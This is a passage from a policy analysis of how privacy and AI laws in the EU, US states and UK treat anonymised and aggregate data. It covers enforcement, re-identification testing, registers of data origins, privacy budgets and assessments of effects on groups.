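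The health regulation also addresses harm that involves no re-identification. It forbids organisations from using data obtained through it to make decisions that harm a person or a group, including offering worse terms for insurance or credit. The ban applies even to organisations that asked only for anonymised statistics, so an insurer could not obtain a table of illness by district this way and use it to raise premiums in the worst districts. The regulation comes closer than the other laws to protecting the rejected loan applicant, but it covers only data obtained through the new health system. Most of its rules on such uses do not apply until March 2029, so nobody yet knows how well regulators will detect violations.

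### Whether anyone enforces the promises

The best-known American case concerned Avast, a maker of antivirus software. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Avast had told users it would share their data only in anonymous and aggregate form, while a subsidiary sold detailed browsing histories with a unique code for each browser. Some of its contracts did not forbid buyers to re-identify users, and others had prohibitions worded so that buyers could still link the histories to people. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising.

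The case shows that a regulator can enforce a public promise, but the regulator used a general ban on deceiving consumers, not California's conditions. The sales also became widely known only after journalists reported them in early 2020. A buyer who quietly breaks a contract is harder to catch, because the seller may never find out.

No prosecution under the British offence appears to have been reported since it took effect in 2018. The offence may have deterred some people, but someone can re-identify a record without leaving a trace outside their computer. Japan's regulator does not appear to have publicised any order over the misuse of anonymously processed information either.

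Making re-identification an offence can also deter researchers who test whether anonymisation works. In 2016 researchers at the University of Melbourne decoded the disguised ID numbers of doctors in a published file of Australian medical claims and told the government, which took the file down. The government then proposed to make re-identifying its published data a crime, backdated to the day it announced the plan. The bill lapsed in 2019. In Britain, security researchers raised similar objections, and Parliament added a defence for people who test de-identification in the public interest. They must not intend harm and must notify the regulator or the organisation responsible, within 72 hours if feasible. This is a sensible compromise, but researchers must still rely on a defence that no court seems to have interpreted.

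### What the duties cost

The American rule imposes the largest burden because a company must keep count of even its anonymised data. One commenter calculated that a bank making two transfers a month, each covering 450 different people, would exceed the limit for financial data within a year (2 × 12 × 450 = 10,800). The Department of Justice answered that the financial services exemption probably covers most such transfers and that nobody had supplied evidence of the cost. Companies could have estimated how many of their deals the rule would affect, though they could hardly have measured its cost before it existed.

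The evidence on lost research is also thin. In interviews the department cites, one person said that data-sharing systems had taken much longer to build because of security requirements, and another expected the burden to limit collaboration with the listed countries. Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program* page tells researchers who are unsure whether the rule applies to contact the compliance office before proceeding. Some will presumably drop a project instead, even if the rule would have allowed it.

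The department rejected the complaint that it had removed the reason to anonymise, saying that a company can use de-identification, aggregation and encryption to meet the security requirements for a restricted deal. Encryption is not enough by itself, because whoever obtains the key can read the data. The department's answer holds for the lender that hires a firm in Shanghai, since better anonymisation may let the deal go ahead, but not for a sale, which is illegal however well the lender protects the records.

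The damage to incentives is probably small, because the same lender still benefits from anonymising under other privacy laws and can sell the file in most of the world. A privacy law that gave companies no benefit for anonymising would do more harm, since they might then keep names they do not need. California's conditions largely avoid this problem, because a promise and a contract clause are a small burden compared with the duties a company escapes by de-identifying its data. However, these conditions do little to help outsiders find out what the company does with that data.

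## How AI rules could cover aggregate and derived data

The laws in the last section mostly attach duties to anonymised data itself. Another approach is to regulate what people do with an analysis, whatever data went into it. Several AI laws partly do this, but most still apply only if a system processes personal data.

### What triggers the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by having a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets public benefits or scoring people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls within the list. Adding a human reviewer does not remove the system from the list, although it can take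 a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

The duties that follow don't depend on personal data either. Under Article 10, the developer must choose training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, record where they came from, and look for biases and gaps. The developer must also build in automatic logging, enter the system in an EU database and tell buyers how accurate it is. Article 27 requires public bodies, and companies that use such a system for credit scoring or for life or health insurance, to assess beforehand how it could affect people's fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect.

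These rules apply to the software firm that built a lending model from anonymised loan records and had no obligations under the GDPR. The firm would have to document why it used records from only 200 past borrowers and whether that was enough, but it would owe most of this documentation to regulators. A refused applicant could ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision (Article 86), though the explanation probably would not reveal how few borrowers' records were used to build the model.

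One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system predicts the yearly medical costs of a risk group so that an insurer can set the premium for the group's members. The Act can therefore apply to a prediction about a group as well as to a score for one person.

The draft's list also omits car insurance, home insurance and loans for travel. It leaves out tools that only set interest rates, even if they use a credit score, unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness. Systems that group customers to study how they use a service are also excluded. The Commission says that these systems and pricing simulations "represent an earlier step in the value chain", even if somebody later uses their results. That is reasonable for a marketing study, but deciding which borrowers to group together is also an early step, and it largely determined who got a loan.

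A very simple analysis may not count as an AI system. Separate Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some basic statistical predictions, such as using a historical average as a forecast. A bank that looked up the 20% default rate in a table and refused everyone in that group could argue that the Act does not apply to it.

### The profiling clause

A developer can exempt a system whose use is on the high-risk list from the high-risk rules if the developer judges that it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). For example, the system may do only a narrow procedural task, or only prepare for an assessment that somebody else makes. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so only a system that uses personal data can count as profiling people.

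The loan model clearly profiles applicants, because the bank enters their details, so its developer cannot use the exemption. The clause gives less protection when the input is only aggregate data. Suppose a firm sells a benefits agency a tool that ranks districts by how often past claims contained errors, and caseworkers consult the ranking when deciding whether someone is eligible. The tool processes only counts, so it does not profile anyone, and the firm could argue that the tool merely prepares for the caseworkers' assessment.

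The Commission's guidelines would make that argument difficult but not impossible. An output counts as preparatory only if it gives general background, without evaluating a particular case or making a recommendation about it. If the ranking also fed automatically into a second program that scored each claim, the Commission would treat the two programs as a single system, so the firm could not avoid the rules by splitting its product.

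Developers that exempt their own systems must still write down their reasons and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, and the EDPB and the EDPS objected in January 2026. The EU's legislators kept it, according to the law firm Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026). However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the requirement that the entry summarise why the developer thinks the exemption applies. Outsiders can see which condition the developer relies on, but only the authorities can demand its reasoning.

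The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and developers may keep selling copies of an unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear whether refitting a credit model on a new year's loans counts as a significant design change. If it does not, lenders could keep refitting and using exempt models for many years.

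### California, Colorado and the UK

California's rules on automated decisions apply to technology that "processes personal information" and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*. The decision must also be significant. JD Supra's *California’s 2026 CCPA Regulations* lists decisions to provide or deny lending, housing, education, work and healthcare, and notes that targeted advertising alone does not count. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They must also assess the risks before using personal information to train such technology, but not before using de-identified records. Much of banks' customer data is exempt because it falls under a federal financial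 privacy law.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The replacement drops the old law's duty of reasonable care and its annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

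The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and affects the outcome of a decision about someone's job, loan, home, insurance, healthcare, education or public benefits. Developers of this technology must describe to buyers "the categories of data, including personal data, used to train" it, which seems to include anonymised records. A lender must give a refused applicant a plain explanation within 30 days, and the applicant can then ask which types and sources of personal data the lender used. The lender must also offer a human review if that is "commercially reasonable". Applicants have no right to have a score or prediction corrected, and the law does not cover spreadsheets that people analyse themselves without machine learning.

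The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they inform the people affected, let them contest the result and arrange human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The campaign group Privacy International objects in *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* that the change shifts the burden from organisations to individuals. The rules still apply only when a decision about a person uses that person's personal data.

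The table shows how each law would treat the loan example and two decisions about groups, assuming the underlying data are truly anonymous and the lender has no special exemption.

| Stage | EU AI Act (from December 2027) | California | Colorado | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank sells its anonymised loan file | No | No | No | No |
| A firm builds a lending model from the file | Yes; it must check and document the data | No | Partly; it must tell lenders which categories of data it used | No |
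| The model scores an applicant | Yes | Yes, if the score largely replaces human judgement | Yes, if the score affects the result | Yes, under general data protection law |
| The lender refuses the applicant | Yes; the applicant can ask for an explanation | On the same condition | On the same condition, with notice and a possible review | Yes, with extra safeguards if no human takes a meaningful part |
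| A health insurer sets a premium for a risk group | Yes | No | Not until it places a person in the group | Not until it places a person in the group |
| The police send patrols to a crime hotspot | Probably not | No | No | No |

Only the AI Act requires anyone to examine the data at the modelling stage, and only for the uses it lists. A crime map probably falls outside that list because the entries on policing concern systems that assess a person or a piece of evidence.

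### Duties that follow the use

The most direct remedy would extend the AI Act's approach by having lawmakers name the decisions that matter, including where the police patrol or which clinics a health authority closes. Anyone who built or used an analysis for such a decision would have to document, test and explain it, even if it contained no personal data. This would address harm from data that can't be traced to individuals, but wouldn't make any data harder to trace. Developers would pay first and probably pass the cost on to lenders, public bodies and their customers.

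A developer could try to avoid these duties by describing its product as market research. Regulators could respond by looking at how customers actually use the product. Colorado's law does this to some extent, because its duties can also begin when a developer learns that customers are using the product for covered decisions, as long as that use fits the product's intended purpose and the contract.

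A list of covered uses will always omit something, as the AI Act omits travel loans and car insurance. Lawmakers could instead cover any analysis that significantly affects people, but it is hard to say which analyses that would include. For example, a supermarket's sales figures affect its staff if it uses them to set opening hours.

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned about this kind of breadth in 2018. Her example was a nightlife street in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, where a project collected data on noise, crowds and the weather to predict and prevent trouble. Purtova argued that even the weather readings could count as personal data, because the project used the data to influence how people behaved there. If nearly all information counts as personal data, data protection becomes "the law of everything", and organisations cannot meaningfully carry out its many duties for all of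 it.

This is a strong argument against widening the definition of personal data. It is weaker against duties based on how data is used, because Purtova herself suggested organising the law around the harms that information causes instead of whether it is personal. A rule for lending models can require an accuracy test without giving everyone in the old loan file a right of access and erasure.

California's regulator faced a practical version of the same objection when commenters complained that its draft definition of automated decision-making technology could cover spreadsheets and calculators. The final rules were narrower, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Excluding calculators is sensible, but it is harder to justify excluding tools because they are simple, since a refusal based on a spreadsheet harms the applicant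 as much as one based on a neural network.

Duties based on how data is used would also preserve most of the incentive to anonymise it. The software firm would have these duties whether or not its loan file contained names, but the GDPR would also apply if it did.

Privacy International wants the UK to ban some uses of AI outright, including behavioural prediction. A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to assess, because the regulator does not have to judge the quality of an assessment. But "behavioural prediction" could describe a forecast of whether someone will repay a loan, so lawmakers would have to define the banned uses more narrowly.

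### A register of data and models

A person refused a loan can usually find out which lender refused it, but not which model the lender used or where the model's data came from. In a register of origins, each company in the chain would record what data it received and from whom, what it did to the data, and who got the result. The lender's entry would list the model, the model's entry would list the loan file, and the file's entry would list the bank that anonymised it and whoever tested the anonymised version.

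The register would help people discover re-identification and unfair treatment, though it would not prevent either. If someone showed that a file could be traced to individuals, every company holding a copy could learn of it. If the file turned out to have errors, lenders could find out which of their models relied on it.

Parts of such a register exist. The EU database will list high-risk systems, and Colorado requires developers to tell buyers about their training data. The EU also requires companies that supply a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give its developer the necessary information and technical access, and amendments make breaches punishable by fines. This rule covers models, tools, services and components but does not mention datasets, so it is unclear whether a company that sells only an anonymised file must sign such an agreement.

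Every company in the chain would bear some of the cost, and small ones would be hit hardest. Companies would also have good commercial reasons to keep their register entries vague, and an entry such as "consumer credit data from several European sources" would be nearly useless. Many files have changed hands so often that nobody knows where they came from. Criminals could use a detailed public register to find out who holds detailed histories of whom. A workable register would probably make the links between companies public but limit descriptions of the data to regulators and approved researchers.

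### Regulating the release process

*Anonymization and Risk* (2016), by the American legal scholars Ira Rubinstein and Woodrow Hartzog, proposes regulating data releases the way the law regulates data security, instead of arguing over whether data are truly anonymous. Security law usually requires a company to take reasonable precautions, given what it holds and who might attack, rather than to build an unbreakable system. Rules for releasing data could apply the same test, taking into account how sensitive and extensive the data are, who receives them, what the recipients promise, and what technical controls apply.

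Under this approach, a data holder could be liable for carelessness before anyone had been identified, but would not automatically be liable if a skilled attacker defeated careful protections. A regulator could have found New York's release of badly disguised taxi records unreasonable without first determining how many drivers were identifiable.

A company can follow rules about process carefully and still produce a traceable file. The organisers of the Heritage Health Prize took more care than most data holders do, yet their two experts reached very different estimates of the risk of re-identification. Such rules may also encourage companies to produce documents instead of taking precautions, and they do not help the loan applicant, whose problem is not re-identification.

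Regular attack tests would make the process rules stricter. Someone other than the data holder would try to identify people in the data before release, and again at set intervals or after a major advance in re-identification tools. The law would have to specify what the attacker is assumed to know, since that assumption explains most of the gap between the two Heritage estimates. It would also have to legally protect testers wherever re-identification is an offence.

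Weinbaum and Kamp's *In these changing times, anonymization cannot keep up with AI* gives a reason to repeat the tests. The two privacy lawyers, who work at a software company, argued in 2025 that whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them. They now think AI is changing too quickly for such judgements to last, and that good data governance protects privacy more reliably. Their point about one-off assessments is fair, but governance also depends on the holder's word unless somebody checks it.

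Some tests are now cheap to run, as the AI searches of Anthropic's interviews showed, but confirming the matches takes much longer than finding them. The data holder would normally pay the tester, which gives testers who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Regulators could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the testers themselves and charging holders a fee.

A file can also pass a re-identification test while many people in it remain identifiable. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 records chosen at random from a file of one million and identifies nobody. By a standard statistical rule, the attack's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 people in the whole file. A different attack might identify more. If the file is already public when it fails a test, the result comes too late to protect the people in it.

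A re-identification test can itself expose people. Someone must check each match against the real name, so a holder that had deleted the names might have to restore them. Sending interviews or medical notes to a commercial AI model would create another copy. Testing is safer if testers work inside the holder's secure system and report only how many matches were correct. The Census Bureau's plan to publish test tables with a simulated confidential file is safer still, though it cannot show exactly how well an attack would work on the real answers.

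### A limit on all releases from one source

An attack test on one file can miss what several releases reveal together. Privacy campaigners call this the mosaic effect, and Privacy International's submission to the British government lists it among the risks of AI. The remedy would be a running privacy budget like the Census Bureau's for 2020, but covering everything a data holder publishes or sells from the same records. When the budget ran out, the holder could release nothing more from those records.

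This kind of limit protects against reconstruction and re-identification. The bank would still have refused, because adding enough noise to hide any one borrower barely changed the group's default rate.

It also controls only one source at a time. Suppose a hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy each hold records about the same patient, and each keeps its total epsilon at 2. An attacker who starts out 1% sure that the patient has a certain illness could become at most 7% sure from one holder's releases. If all three reveal information about the illness, the limits add up to 6, and the attacker could in the worst case become 80% sure. Preventing this would require tracking and limiting the combined epsilon across all three, and somebody would need to hold a very sensitive list of the patients they have in common.

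Researchers would bear much of the burden. Those who asked first would get accurate figures, but later requesters might get none, so somebody would have to decide whose questions matter most. Data on small towns and minority groups would lose the most detail. Where the law forbids random noise, as the Commerce Department's order now does for the US census, agencies have no epsilon to add up. An agency could still run a reconstruction attack on all its past tables before publishing a new one, but it would not know in advance how many more tables it could safely publish.

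### Measuring effects on groups

The loan applicant and the residents of a crime hotspot need evidence of what an analysis does to people like them, and an assessment of group impact would provide some. A lender would report how many past borrowers each important group in its model was based on, how uncertain that group's default rate was, and how refusal rates differed between ethnic groups, sexes and ages. For each area, a police force would publish patrol hours, searches and what the searches found, and would separate crimes that residents reported from those that officers discovered.

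This is the best remedy for the loan applicant, because it could show that the margin of error around the group's default rate included the bank's break-even point. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment is a step towards it. The European Union now lets organisations reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments, which avoids duplicate work. But organisations that mostly copy those parts may repeat an analysis of risks to the people in the records and overlook the people the model will be used to assess.

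The amendments also make it easier to test for bias. Companies often lack data on ethnicity or health because holding such information is risky and usually unlawful. Developers and users of AI systems may now process it to detect and correct discrimination, but only if anonymised or synthetic data would not work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, and they may not let any other party see it. These rules sensibly protect the people concerned, but they also prevent an independent auditor from inspecting the same data or repeating the test a year later. The auditor might have to send the developer a program to run and accept the totals it produces.

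The choice of groups matters as much as the method. Lenders would need to report on the groups their own models create, such as renters with car loans, as well as the groups that discrimination law protects, because the law does not cover the former.

Small numbers are a problem for any such report. If a lender refuses six of 20 applicants from a minority, the refusal rate is 30%, but the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the true rate could be 10%, the same as everyone else's in the earlier example. Publishing the result for each town would be worse. If a table showed that the lender had refused all three applicants from a small community, their neighbours would know that each of them had been refused. The lender would have to combine areas or years, which would protect the applicants but might hide a problem at one branch.

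Lenders and police forces would have to pay for collecting and checking the figures. They could defeat the purpose by measuring and reporting a disparity without changing anything. Requiring them to justify or correct large disparities would help, although somebody would then have to judge the justifications.

### What regulators could manage

All these remedies need regulators with time and technical skill, and both are scarce. The European Union said it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because national supervisory bodies were set up late, and it urged the Commission to provide enough permanent staff for the AI Office. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports that its voluntary work with companies on AI products has increased significantly. According to ArentFox Schiff, only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per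 violation.

Suppose a regulator has 5,000 systems on its register and can examine 50 a year. Each developer then has a 1% chance of an inspection. If proper testing costs €50,000 a year, a developer that cares only about money will skip it unless the fine exceeds €5 million. Regulators can improve the odds of inspection by concentrating on large datasets and important decisions. Complaints are a poor guide to which systems to inspect, because people rarely know that an anonymous dataset has affected them.

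Regulators can get more help if they let others see the evidence. Under the amended AI Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through its regulator, which must request it from the company if necessary. Journalists and university researchers have no such right. Yet a television programme prompted the complaints that led to the French inspections of IQVIA, and reporters at The Markup compared PredPol's predictions with police records. Giving approved researchers access to group outcomes and the results of attack tests would cost far less than hiring enough inspectors to do the same work.
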